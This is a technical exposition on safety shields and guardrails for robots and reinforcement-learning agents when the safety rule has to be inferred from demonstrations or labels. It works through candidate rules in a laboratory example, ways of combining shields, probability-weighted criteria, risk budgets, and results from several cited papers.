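H4 fits both of the supervisor's labels because it rejects the run in which the robot picked up a chemical and entered, and accepts the run in which the robot only entered. But a shield for H1, H2 and H3 lets a robot that has touched nothing visit the kitchen, come back and immediately pick up a chemical. All three candidates accept this run, even though it breaks the supervisor's rule. The same shield would then ban the robot from the kitchen forever, so a shield can be very strict and still fail to enforce the supervisor's rule.

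Omitting the true rule from the candidate set is harmless if that rule accepts everything that all the candidates accept, because the proof still works. For example, the supervisor might forbid entry only when the robot is both carrying and unwashed. A shield for H1, H2 and H3 never allows such an entry, so it enforces this rule too. The omission is dangerous when the true rule forbids something that all the candidates permit. Learners biased toward small automata are prone to this, because an extra prohibition often needs an extra state. H4's automaton has four states and the others have three each, so a search that stops after the smallest few automata could easily miss H4.

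Expanding the search only as needed to fit the data does not solve the problem. When Chou and colleagues do not know how many boxes make up an obstacle, they add boxes until some arrangement explains the demonstrations. The resulting count is a lower bound on the true number, and if it is too low, the supposedly safe region may be unsafe.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) criticise methods that track uncertainty about which hypothesis is right but never consider whether all of them are wrong. In their main illustration, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's model of human preferences doesn't include distance from the table. They therefore estimate how well the model explains the person's behaviour. They assume that a person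 with goal θ chooses an input with probability proportional to exp(−β × its cost under θ). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at very large β they choose almost perfectly. Other methods usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ. If no goal explains the pushes, the probability moves to low values of β for every θ, and the robot can detect that its model doesn't explain the correction.

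This would help with the supervisor whose two later labels eliminated all three candidates, because a learner that estimated the error rate would find it suspiciously high. It would not help with H4 after the first two labels, because H1, H2 and H3 all explain those labels perfectly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can often explain one input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis, especially if it has many to choose from, and that it may take a lot of varied input before none of them fits.

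Sometimes the evidence comes from an accident. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a robot arm that had learned about a storage rack from two demonstrations and represented it as one box. On its way past, the arm bumped into a second object on the lower shelf. The program determined that no single box could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, switched to two boxes, and planned a new route that reached the goal. The bump was tolerable, but an equivalent mistake might not be if a robot were carrying a dangerous chemical.

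### Rules that include someone else's brakes

The proof also requires a correct model of the environment, and a learned rule can implicitly contain an environment model. Suppose a program learns a rule by watching a skilled driver avoid the trees in a forest. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common class of methods would learn the set of all states from which that driver could no longer avoid a crash, which is larger than the set of states where the car is hitting a tree. Safe demonstrations cannot separate the two sets, because a driver who never hits a tree never enters a state that makes hitting one inevitable.

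The learned rule already includes the shield's backward step, computed for the demonstrator's brakes and steering. If another vehicle with weaker brakes uses the rule, it can reach a state where a collision is unavoidable while still on the permitted side of the learned boundary. Running the backward step again with the new vehicle's dynamics restores safety, because the states the rule forbids include all the real collisions. But if the new vehicle has better brakes, the shield will block manoeuvres the vehicle could have completed safely. Every candidate inferred from the same demonstrations is likely to have the same bias, so intersecting them does not remove it.

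### Why intersecting finished shields can trap the robot

Engineers may already have a shield for each candidate. Restricting the agent to the actions that every shield allows can leave it with no action to take.

Suppose the robot can leave the laboratory on a conveyor belt. It can wait on the platform beside the belt, but once it steps on, it cannot stop until it has taken the left or right exit at a junction. One candidate forbids the left exit and another forbids the right. Both candidates' shields allow the robot onto the belt, because each candidate still permits one exit. At the junction, the first shield's list contains only "right" and the second's only "left", so their intersection is empty.

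Continuing the backward computation fixes this. The junction has no action left, so the computation removes it. The belt leads only to the junction, so the computation removes that next. It keeps the platform because the robot can wait there, but removes the action "step on". The finished shield therefore stops the robot two moves before the two rules conflict.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) proves that intersecting the lists and then removing dead ends gives exactly the most permissive shield for the combined rule. An enforcer that keeps both rules also keeps each one separately, so each rule's most permissive shield allows everything that enforcer allows. The intersection therefore loses no acceptable behaviour, but it may include dead ends, which must be removed to match a shield computed from scratch.

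Combining shields this way works on lists of allowed actions but not on replacement actions. Suppose one post-shield corrects "left" to "right" and passes the result to a second, which corrects "right" to "left". The robot then breaks the first rule. Cano and colleagues note that pre-shields and post-shields both come from the same maximally permissive strategy, so designers can combine the lists first and then choose a replacement.

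Some environments have no dead ends to remove. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies several programs, each with its own objective, that take turns steering one robot. At every step, the program in control may choose only actions that all the others classify as safe. Such an action always exists if the objectives are *mutually safety-closed*, meaning that any path that could still be completed to satisfy each objective separately could also be completed to satisfy them all together. The path to the junction violates this condition, but the laboratory without the belt meets it because a robot that has broken none of the rules can keep them all by waiting. Intersecting the three separate shields is therefore enough in that laboratory.

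### Combining shields during a run

Corsi and colleagues developed their method for rules that change while a robot is moving. Their robot navigates among fixed obstacles but senses only a small square around itself. They divide the square into cells and give each cell its own rule, "stay out of this cell." A rule applies only while its cell contains an obstacle.

Even their coarsest grid has 400 cells and so 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations of rules, far too many to prepare a shield for each. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step would be slow. Instead, they compute one shield per cell in advance, and during the run they intersect the shields for the occupied cells and remove the dead ends. This second step is faster than starting from scratch because the separate shields have already excluded many transitions.

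Building the model in advance took about two minutes for the coarsest grid, and computing the shields took about one minute. For the finest grid, each stage took between nine and ten minutes. Updates during the run took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. Over 70 random navigation problems for each grid, the method was almost always faster than recomputing from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. The shields kept the robot safe, as the proof guarantees, but in some simulations the robot got stuck and made no further progress.

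Changing the rules also raises the problem of *safe handover*. When the robot moves and sees a new obstacle, its current position may lie outside the new shield's winning region, leaving the new shield with no safe action. To ensure that the robot always has a safe action, Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. Each shield can therefore keep the robot safe indefinitely within the area that was visible when the shield was computed. If the new shield doesn't cover the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old one until a later shield does. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, so an area seen to be clear stays clear.

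### Adapting the method to inferred rules

In that experiment, all the rules are in force, and the robot can tell this from its sensors. With inferred rules, only one candidate is true, and the robot cannot tell which from its sensors. Intersecting all the candidates is still possible, but removing dead ends becomes harder and handover has to work differently.

An obstacle blocks a cell regardless of what the robot did earlier, but what each candidate rule allows depends on the robot's history. Looking up the actions each candidate allows is still easy, but finding dead ends may require searching all the combined states of the candidates' automata. The navigation timings are therefore weak evidence of how fast the method would be with a large set of unrelated automata.

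Handover to a new shield is simple when feedback eliminates a candidate. The combined rule becomes weaker and the winning region can only grow, so the robot is already inside the new region. Handover is harder when a candidate joins the set, perhaps because someone has widened the search or withdrawn a label. If H4 joins during a run, the enforcer must first replay the whole recorded trace through H4's automaton to find its current state. If the robot has visited the kitchen but touched nothing since, the new shield can take over and block pick-ups until the robot washes. If the robot has already picked something up, it has violated H4, and no shield can undo that.

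Keeping the old shield in control would not help, because its designers did not allow for H4. The fence works because it forbids everything unseen. Doing the same for an inferred rule would mean forbidding everything the supervisor has not explicitly approved, so the robot could do little more than wait and visit the kitchen once.

### What it costs in the laboratory

With H1, H2 and H3 all in the set, the conservative shield is the same as the shield for H1 alone, because H1 forbids everything that H2 or H3 forbids. After its first pick-up, the robot can never enter the kitchen again, however often it washes.

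H1 has a probability of 0.2, but the result would be the same if it were one in a million. An enforcer could drop improbable candidates, but it would then need a posterior and would lose the guarantee.

Now suppose the supervisor correctly labels the run "pick up, put down, wash, enter" as safe. Only H1 forbids this run, so H1 leaves the set, and the probabilities of H2 and H3 rise to 0.625 and 0.375.

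| State of the robot | Probability that entry is permitted, before and after the label | Shield for H1, H2 and H3 | Shield for H2 and H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has touched nothing (CCC) | 1, then 1 | allows | allows |
| Carrying, unwashed (AAA) | 0, then 0 | blocks | blocks |
| Empty-handed, unwashed (AAC) | 0.3, then 0.375 | blocks | blocks |
| Carrying, washed (ACA) | 0.5, then 0.625 | blocks | blocks |
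| Empty-handed, washed (ACC) | 0.8, then 1 | blocks | allows |

The robot may now enter after a pick-up only if it has both washed and put the chemical down, although neither H2 nor H3 requires both. The shield therefore enforces a rule that is not one of the candidates, and that rule is certainly too strict if H2 or H3 is the true rule. In ACA, the shield blocks an entry that the supervisor would probably permit.

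If the building has both a sink and a shelf, conservative enforcement delays the robot by only one extra step. But if it has a sink and no shelf, a robot that has picked up a chemical can never put it down, so it can never enter again, even though H2 would let it in after a wash. In general, if each candidate has its own condition for lifting a ban, the robot must meet all of them under conservative enforcement, and it is shut out if any one is impossible.

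Satisfying every candidate can make a robot much less efficient in practice. In their work on uncertain constraints, Chou and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a maze after five demonstrations that revealed five obstacles but little about their size. A planner that stayed clear of every possible obstacle used a control effort of 6.29. One that weighed the possibilities and updated them during the flight used 1.28 on average. The second planner still avoided any state from which a collision would be inevitable. Its sensor had a range of two metres, so the drone could approach a doubtful area, look, and turn away if necessary. The laboratory robot cannot resolve its uncertainty this way, because looking at the kitchen door does not reveal what the supervisor wants.

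### When no safe action remains

If the robot starts on the conveyor belt, its start state is outside the winning region and no conservative shield exists. The true rule may still be easy to keep, since each candidate has a shield of its own. The combined rule is impossible to keep because the robot doesn't know which exit is forbidden.

With many candidates, it may be hard to see which ones conflict. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every possible enforcer. In their example, the environment chooses an integer *x* at each step and the system chooses an integer *y*. The first requirement is that *y* must be above 1 at the step after any *x* below 2. The second is that *y* must be below *x* at any step where *x* is at least 2. Either is easy to meet alone.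 But if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the second *y* must be above 1 and below 2, and no integer is.

The program finds such sequences by writing out the requirements for a fixed number of steps and using a solver to search for environment moves that cause a violation whatever the system does. If the solver finds none, the program tries more steps. Some conflicts appear only if the environment reacts to the system's earlier moves, so the program can also search for strategies that react in this way. For a set of candidate rules, this kind of explanation would show a designer which ones conflict and in what situation.

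One response to a clash is to enforce as many candidates as possible. Chou and colleagues tested a version of this on a drone with a payload of unknown weight and obstacles of uncertain size. No flight could satisfy every possible constraint and reach the goal in time. A planner that added randomly sampled constraints until no plan remained broke an average of 1.30 constraints per flight. Their method, which chose the plan most likely to be safe, broke an average of 0.54. So when a planner can't satisfy every candidate, it matters which ones it gives up.

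A more reliable solution is to provide a fallback that is safe under every candidate in every state. The intersection then cannot become empty during a run, because any state in which no candidate is broken has at least one safe action. Waiting is such a fallback in the laboratory, and an emergency stop would be one on the conveyor belt. Some methods for deciding when to ask a human assume that the designer has supplied such a fallback policy. But a fallback that is safe at first may not stay safe. A drone waiting for instructions can hover only until its battery runs down, so its model has to include the battery and a place to land.

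### Whether more feedback repairs the over-blocking

Defenders of conservative enforcement can reply that its extra restrictions are temporary, because each correct label or demonstration can eliminate candidates, and the shield allows more as the set shrinks. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) show how this works for demonstrations. They describe each way of behaving by a list of averages, such as how often a car speeds or drives too close to another. The unknown constraints are limits on weighted sums of these averages. Any mixture of behaviours that respect these limits also respects them, so the method allows the demonstrated behaviours and all their mixtures. They prove that everything in this set is safe, and that no larger set is certain to be.

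The set grows with each new kind of demonstration. If the demonstrators behave optimally for their own goals, and those goals come from the same distribution as the robot's future tasks, the expected loss from being too cautious falls to zero. A similar result holds for approximately optimal demonstrators. However, the number of demonstrations needed may be large, because it depends on how many corners the true safe set has, and this can grow very quickly with the number of averages in the description. For a set with 100 corners, the paper's formula gives a worst-case bound of about 15,200 optimal demonstrations to reduce the probability of any loss to 5%, though fewer may be enough.

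These demonstrations come from people who already know the constraints and can use everything they permit. The laboratory robot's own runs are much less informative, because the conservative shield allows only runs that satisfy H1, H2 and H3. If the supervisor labels one of these runs safe, that label eliminates no candidates. An unsafe label would eliminate all three. The supervisor would give that label if the true rule were H4 and the robot picked up a chemical straight after visiting the kitchen. This would show that the true rule was not among the candidates, but only after the robot had broken it.

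Watching the shielded robot can therefore show that the whole set is wrong, but not which candidate is right. After a thousand uneventful days, H1 would still be in the set and the robot would still be barred from the kitchen. To eliminate H1, the supervisor has to judge a run that the shield would block, such as "pick up, put down, wash, enter". Someone has to demonstrate, simulate or describe that run in a question.

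## Weighing candidates by probability

Conservative enforcement ignores how probable each candidate is. An enforcer with a posterior can discount the unlikely rules, but its designer must first decide what it means for a run to satisfy a distribution over rules. Although a run either satisfies or breaks a single rule, satisfying a distribution has no standard definition, as Shah and colleagues point out in their work on planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS), and several definitions are reasonable.

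### Four ways to satisfy a distribution

Each of the four PUnS criteria gives a finished run *τ* a score, which the robot tries to maximise. Let *s*(*τ*, φ) be +1 if *τ* satisfies the rule φ and −1 if *τ* breaks it.

- *Most likely*: the score is *s*(*τ*, φ*), where φ* is the most probable rule. The other rules don't count.
- *Maximum coverage*: the score is Σ *s*(*τ*, φ), summed over all the candidates. Every candidate counts equally.
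- *Minimum regret*: the score is Σ P(φ) *s*(*τ*, φ), so each candidate counts in proportion to its probability.
- *Chance-constrained*: the score is the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable rules, taken in order until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of failure.

The PUnS criterion called "minimum regret" maximises expected satisfaction. Each rule scores +1 if the run satisfies it and −1 if the run breaks it, so expected satisfaction equals 1 minus twice the total probability of the rules that the run breaks. The name is misleading because, in decision theory, the regret of a choice under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best choice for that hypothesis, and the minimax regret rule minimises the largest shortfall without using probabilities.

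In the laboratory, a robot that waits forever gets the top score on all four criteria. PUnS formulas usually also require some things to happen eventually, which rules out doing nothing. The criteria give different results when a task requires the robot to enter the kitchen after a pick-up. With δ = 0.2, the chance-constrained criterion drops H1, because H2 and H3 together have a probability of 0.8.

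| What the robot does after a pick-up | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance-constrained, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Enters empty-handed and washed | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Enters carrying and washed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Enters empty-handed and unwashed | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Enters carrying and unwashed | −1 | −3 | −1 | −0.8 |

If the robot has time to wash or to put the chemical down, but not both, minimum regret selects washing because H2 is more probable than H3. Maximum coverage ranks the two choices equally, since each breaks two of the three rules. Minimax regret would also rank them equally, because each choice breaks one rule that the other would have kept.

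Two of the criteria also depend on how the learner writes its list. If the list contains a second formula that means the same as H3, maximum coverage counts H3 twice and favours putting the chemical down. If H2 appears as two slightly different washing rules with a probability of 0.25 each, H3 becomes the most likely rule, and a robot that follows it has no reason to wash. Minimum regret scores do not change wherever the duplicates agree.

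Shah and colleagues constructed an example in which maximum coverage gives a poor result. Two rules, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, require visits to two different sites and forbid a third site. The remaining rule, with a probability of 0.8, requires a visit to that third site. The agent trained for maximum coverage satisfied the two improbable rules and ignored the probable one. The researchers recommend maximum coverage when several experts have each supplied a rule. They recommend minimum regret for rules inferred from demonstrations, and suggest the other two criteria mainly to save computation when a few rules have most of the probability.

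### Setting a table under 25 possible rules

The main test of PUnS was the dinner-table task. The robot places eight objects, and the dinner plate, small plate and bowl must go down in that order because they form a stack. That leaves 6,720 valid orderings. The researchers used the posterior learned from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain one they had. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The automaton for all 25 had 3,025 states, and combining it with the table's 256 possible states gave 774,400 states.

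They trained agents under different criteria by reinforcement learning and ran each 20,000 times in a simulation where one placement in five failed.

| Criterion | Formulas kept | Automaton states | Violations of the true rule | Different orderings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
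| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering constraints. The agent that used it broke the true rule in about half of the runs, as one would expect if it placed two of the stacked objects in random order. On a real robot arm, it failed in 8 of 20 runs, while the other three agents succeeded in all 20.

The differences between 3, 5 and 13 violations are less informative, because the agents chose their actions partly at random, which could account for a few errors in 20,000 runs. The agents differed much more in the variety of orderings they used. The minimum-regret agent used fewer than a third of the valid orderings, because it also tried to satisfy constraints that were not in the true rule.

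*Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019), a poster about the same experiment, gives the probabilities of the top four formulas as 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20. The first three add up to 0.74 and all four to 0.94, so the chance-constrained criterion kept three formulas at δ = 0.3 and four at δ = 0.1. The poster ranks the true formula third instead of fourth. If it was fourth, the agent with δ = 0.3 discarded the true rule and still broke it only 13 times, presumably because the three remaining formulas together required the right stacking order. That was lucky, since a discarded rule can just as well contain a prohibition that no other candidate has.

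This early result covered one task and one posterior, and the agents were trying to satisfy the rules without a shield. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), which soon followed from the same group, observes that PUnS policies try to satisfy many candidates at once and may over-constrain the task. It instead uses the posterior to choose runs for a teacher to judge.

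Chou and colleagues extended the approach to infinitely many possible constraints. The probability that a whole plan is safe is the total posterior probability of the constraints that the plan satisfies. Their planner can keep this probability above a set level, maximise it, or minimise the plan's cost divided by it. The last option sets no limit on risk. Suppose the laboratory robot is carrying a chemical and each step costs 1. Washing and entering the kitchen takes two steps and is safe with probability 0.5, which gives a ratio of 4. Washing, putting the chemical on the shelf and then entering takes three steps and is safe with probability 0.8, which gives a ratio of 3.75, so the planner chooses this plan. If the shelf were one step further away, this plan's ratio would rise to 5, and the planner would have the robot carry the chemical into the kitchen to save two steps.

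### How risk accumulates over a run

The PUnS criteria score finished runs, whereas an enforcer has to decide during the run and needs a running total. The *violated mass* after *t* steps is

*Vₜ* = Σ P(φ), summed over the candidates φ that the run has broken by step *t*.

The combined monitor already records which automata are in their broken states, so the enforcer only has to add up their probabilities. The supervisor has the same rule in mind throughout the run. So, if the posterior is right and as long as no new feedback arrives, this sum, the violated mass, is the probability that the run has broken the true rule.

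Entering empty-handed and washed has a 0.2 probability of breaking the true rule, and repeating the entry doesn't raise the violated mass above 0.2. H1 is the only candidate that forbids these entries. If H1 is the true rule, the first entry broke it, and if it isn't, no number of such entries will break the true rule. Treating the entries as independent gambles would wrongly give a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for two entries and make a violation almost certain after a hundred.

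*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) discusses a related mistake in estimating a robot's risk of collision along a path. Adding the collision risks at separate waypoints treats the collisions as mutually exclusive, and multiplying the probabilities of avoiding collision at each waypoint treats them as independent. Neither assumption holds in general. As a planner checks more waypoints on the same path, the sum grows without limit and the collision risk estimated by multiplication approaches 1, although the path is no more dangerous.

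Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. Suppose the robot enters once while carrying and washed, which breaks H1 and H3, and once while empty-handed and unwashed, which breaks H1 and H2. The separate risks are 0.5 and 0.7, so the independence formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The violated mass is 1 because the two entries together break every candidate, even though the supervisor might have approved of either entry alone.

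A limit on the risk of each step therefore cannot control the risk of the whole run. Suppose there are ten equally probable rules, each forbidding a different one of ten doors. A shield that tolerates a 10% risk at every step would let the robot go through all ten doors, which would certainly break the true rule. A 5% limit would be needlessly strict, because the shield would keep blocking a door the robot had already used, even though going through it again could not raise the probability that the robot had broken the true rule.

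Whether a second visit makes things worse depends on the type of harm. If H1 is true because the chemical cannot be washed off, a hundred visits may contaminate the kitchen far more than one. The relevant quantity is then the expected number of forbidden entries, which rises from 0.2 for one visit to 20 for a hundred. Violated mass measures only the probability that the run has broken the rule at least once.

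### A limit that a shield can enforce

Once an automaton is violated, it stays violated, so with a fixed posterior the violated mass never falls during a run. Keeping the violated mass at or below δ is therefore an ordinary safety property.

The automaton for this property is the combined monitor, except that a combined state is now bad if the probabilities of the broken candidates add up to more than δ. The rest of the construction is the same as for a single known rule, so the resulting shield keeps every run within the limit whatever the environment does, and no other shield with this guarantee is more permissive. With δ = 0 it is the conservative shield. A positive δ usually requires a larger product, because the monitor has to keep tracking the remaining candidates after some have been broken, whereas a conservative monitor can stop at the first broken candidate.

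In the laboratory, the shield changes at three values of δ:

| Limit on violated mass | Entries allowed after a pick-up |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.5 | Empty-handed and washed |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.7 | Any entry after washing |
| From 0.7 to just below 1 | Empty-handed and washed; also either carrying and washed or empty-handed and unwashed, but not both in the same run |

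In the last row, the shield has to keep track of what the robot did earlier. If the robot has carried a washed chemical into the kitchen, H1 and H3 are broken, and the shield must protect H2 from then on. If the robot has entered the kitchen unwashed after putting the chemical down, the shield must protect H3.

Below 0.7, a shield that drops improbable rules in advance, as the chance-constrained criterion does, would allow the same entries. In general, the limit on violated mass allows more. With twenty equally probable candidates and δ = 0.1, the limit lets the robot break any two rules, rather than only the two dropped in advance.

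Two assumptions connect the limit on violated mass to the probability of a violation. One is that the environment's behaviour does not depend on which rule is true. In the building with ten doors, a limit of 0.1 allows the robot to use one door. If a colleague who knows the supervisor's rule deliberately steers the robot to the forbidden door, the violated mass is still 0.1, but the robot is certain to break the rule.

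The other assumption is that the posterior is right. After three demonstrations in which the robot entered before touching anything, H1 had a probability of either 0.2 or 0.87, depending on how the learner modelled the demonstrator. With δ = 0.3, the robot may enter the kitchen once it has washed and put the chemical down if the probability is 0.2, but it is permanently barred after its first pick-up if the probability is 0.87. If the true rule is missing from the list of candidates, it adds nothing to the violated mass when the robot breaks it.

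### Random outcomes

So far, the shield has treated every possible move of the environment as if it would happen, which can be far too strict. Suppose the floor outside the kitchen is slippery, and a robot that passes the door has a 1% chance of sliding in. If it is carrying a chemical and has not washed, sliding in breaks all three rules. A shield that limits the violated mass of every run would ban the corridor, because the violated mass would reach 1 in a run where the robot slides in. But passing the door has only a 0.01 probability of breaking the true rule.

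The designer may prefer to limit the overall probability of a violation, accounting for both uncertainty about the rule and chance events in the environment. That probability is the average final violated mass over all possible runs. Limiting it can be reduced to the standard problem of avoiding one known bad state. The reduction adds an artificial bad state, which the run enters with probability (*v′* − *v*)/(1 − *v*) whenever the violated mass rises from *v* to *v′*. The probability of reaching this state equals the average final violated mass, so results about avoiding a known bad state also apply to uncertain rules.

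One of these results is an impossibility theorem from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). The theorem concerns shields that keep every agent's probability of reaching a bad state at or below a threshold and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within the threshold anyway. The classical shield does both when the threshold is zero. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

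Their counterexample for a threshold of 0.5 begins with a random step that takes the agent to state *s*₁ or *s*₂ with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a risky action, and the risky action always leads to the bad state. An agent that takes the risky action only in *s*₁, or only in *s*₂, has a 0.5 probability of disaster, which is acceptable. An agent that would take it in both states is certain to end in disaster.

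Suppose the agent is in *s*₁ and chooses the risky action. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with the acceptable agent that would have been careful in *s*₂. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the risky action in *s*₂ to remain safe, which interferes with the acceptable agent that takes risks only in *s*₂. A longer memory does not help, because each run visits only one of the two states and so gives no evidence of what the agent would have done in the other.

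The laboratory robot can face the same problem. After a pick-up, a lift takes the robot with equal probability to a floor with a sink or a floor with a shelf. The robot can wash at the sink or put the chemical down on the shelf, then enter a kitchen on that floor once or stay out. Entering after washing has a 0.5 probability of breaking the true rule, and entering after putting the chemical down has a 0.7 probability. The overall risk is therefore 0.25 if the robot enters only on the sink floor, 0.35 if it enters only on the shelf floor, and 0.6 if it enters on both. With a limit of 0.4, either plan is acceptable by itself, but the combination is not. A shield checking the robot on the sink floor has no record of the robot's plan for the shelf floor.

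### What a shield can still guarantee

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of one property. Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other situations chance could have led to. "Optimistic" refers to this assumption about the agent, not to a belief about which rule is true. The shield never interferes with an acceptable agent, but it lets the laboratory robot enter on both floors, for a total risk of 0.6. Their *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in those situations. It is safe, but it blocks entry on both floors, and in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield.

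Between these extremes are *saturated shields*, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional agent. There are usually many, and none is best. In the building with the lift, one saturated shield always allows entry on the sink floor. This uses 0.25 of the 0.4 limit and leaves 0.15, so on the shelf floor the shield can allow a robot to enter at random with a probability of up to 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. Another always allows entry on the shelf floor and allows random entry on the sink floor with a probability of up to 20%. The designer has to decide which floor matters more.

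Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They start from a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of what the agent wanted to do. They add each choice to the allowed list if the most dangerous behaviour the enlarged list permits would stay within the threshold. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up some of the permitted risk and leave too little for a useful one later.

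The shield can also grow while the agent is working, but only between runs. If it updated during a run, none of the limit would have been used up when the robot reached the sink floor, so the shield would let it enter. The shield would also let it enter if the lift had gone to the shelf floor instead, so the total risk would again be 0.6.

In tests on small grid worlds and a power-management problem, these constructed shields were often much less restrictive than classical ones. In the largest model, a drone-delivery task with about 87,000 states, an agent that ignored safety had a 91% probability of disaster without a shield. The classical shield removed the risk but allowed only 16% of the agent's choices. With a threshold of 20%, the shield built from logs allowed 74%, at a risk of exactly 20%, and the version that grew between runs allowed 73%. But in a smaller drone task with an agent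 that acted at random, neither version allowed more than the classical shield. A random agent seldom repeats a history, so a list of approved histories helps little. A version that ignored history did better there, but it was much more restrictive in many other tests.

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that see only what has happened so far and what the agent wants to do next. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by requiring more information from the agent. The agent carries a risk budget, which starts at the overall limit. With every action, it must declare how much budget it will have in each state that might come next. The shield checks two conditions:

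1. The average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
2. No declared budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

Before taking the lift, the laboratory robot has a budget of 0.4. It could declare budgets of 0.5 for the sink floor and 0.3 for the shelf floor, which average 0.4. It could then enter on the sink floor, where the risk is 0.5, but not on the shelf floor, where the risk is 0.7. Declaring 0.1 and 0.7 instead would let it enter on the shelf floor but not on the sink floor. The shield can permit either plan because the robot commits to its declared budgets before the lift moves.

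Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any agent acting under these conditions stays within the limit. They also prove that the best policy within the scheme is the best of all policies that respect the limit, provided the designer can calculate the smallest achievable risks exactly. In their experiments, the shielded agents stayed safe throughout training and learned to collect nearly the full reward in four grid worlds, though they learned more slowly in the two where the direct route was dangerous. The calculation was also feasible on a larger problem, a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states.

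This solution works only for an agent trained to declare budgets, so a designer cannot just wrap it around an existing agent. It also needs the probabilities of the environment's safety-relevant transitions. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) removes the second requirement by learning an estimate of future risk from experience. The guarantee then applies on average and depends on the estimate's accuracy.

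### When a label arrives during the run

Like the lift, feedback is an event that the robot cannot predict, and it affects the risk budget in the same way. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the robot enters the kitchen empty-handed and washed, which brings the violated mass to 0.2. The supervisor, who is always right in this example, then labels the entry. With probability 0.2, H1 is the true rule, the label is "unsafe" and the violated mass rises to 1. With probability 0.8, the label is "safe", H1 leaves the set and the violated mass falls to 0. The average violated mass is still 0.2, because a label can reveal whether the robot has already broken the rule but cannot undo a violation.

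After a "safe" label, H2 and H3 have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. If the enforcer applies the 0.4 limit to these new probabilities, the robot may enter while carrying and washed, because that breaks only H3. But the plan as a whole exceeds the limit, even though each decision respects it. A robot that follows the plan from the beginning has a 0.5 probability of breaking the true rule, because it does so if that rule is H1 or H3.

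To keep the original limit, the enforcer has to count the case in which the label was "unsafe". The budget *q* that remains after a "safe" label must satisfy 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × *q* ≤ 0.4, so *q* is at most 0.25. The shield then blocks the second entry, whose risk is 0.375. Resetting the budget after every label limits the risk of each assignment separately, but not the risk over the robot's whole working life, because a robot that receives enough "safe" labels could keep taking new risks until a violation became likely.

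## Bounding risk by the worst plausible candidate

Conservative enforcement blocks an action if any candidate rule forbids it, however unlikely that candidate is, while weighing candidates by probability can approve an action that the true rule forbids. As a middle course, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose discarding the candidates that the evidence has made implausible and applying the strictest of the rest.

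A committee of wise people illustrates the problem. All the members have theories that fit the available data equally well, and one unknown member's theory is correct. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm amounts to a vote, which works if the majority agrees with the correct member. But suppose nine members put the probability at 1% and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, so a committee with a limit of 10% would go ahead. The highest estimate can never be below the correct one, so a committee that acts only when the highest estimate is within the limit is safe. The drawback is that one member with a far-fetched theory can veto everything, which is why the method also considers how plausible each theory is.

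In this work, a *theory* assigns probabilities to observations and gives a probability of harm for each action in each situation. The enforcer, called a guardrail, calculates an upper bound on an action's true probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a limit *C*.

### The bound for independent data

The simpler theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the list of theories is countable, that no two theories predict the same distribution, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The posterior probability of the true theory then converges to 1, so from some point on that theory is the most probable.

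For each action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger.

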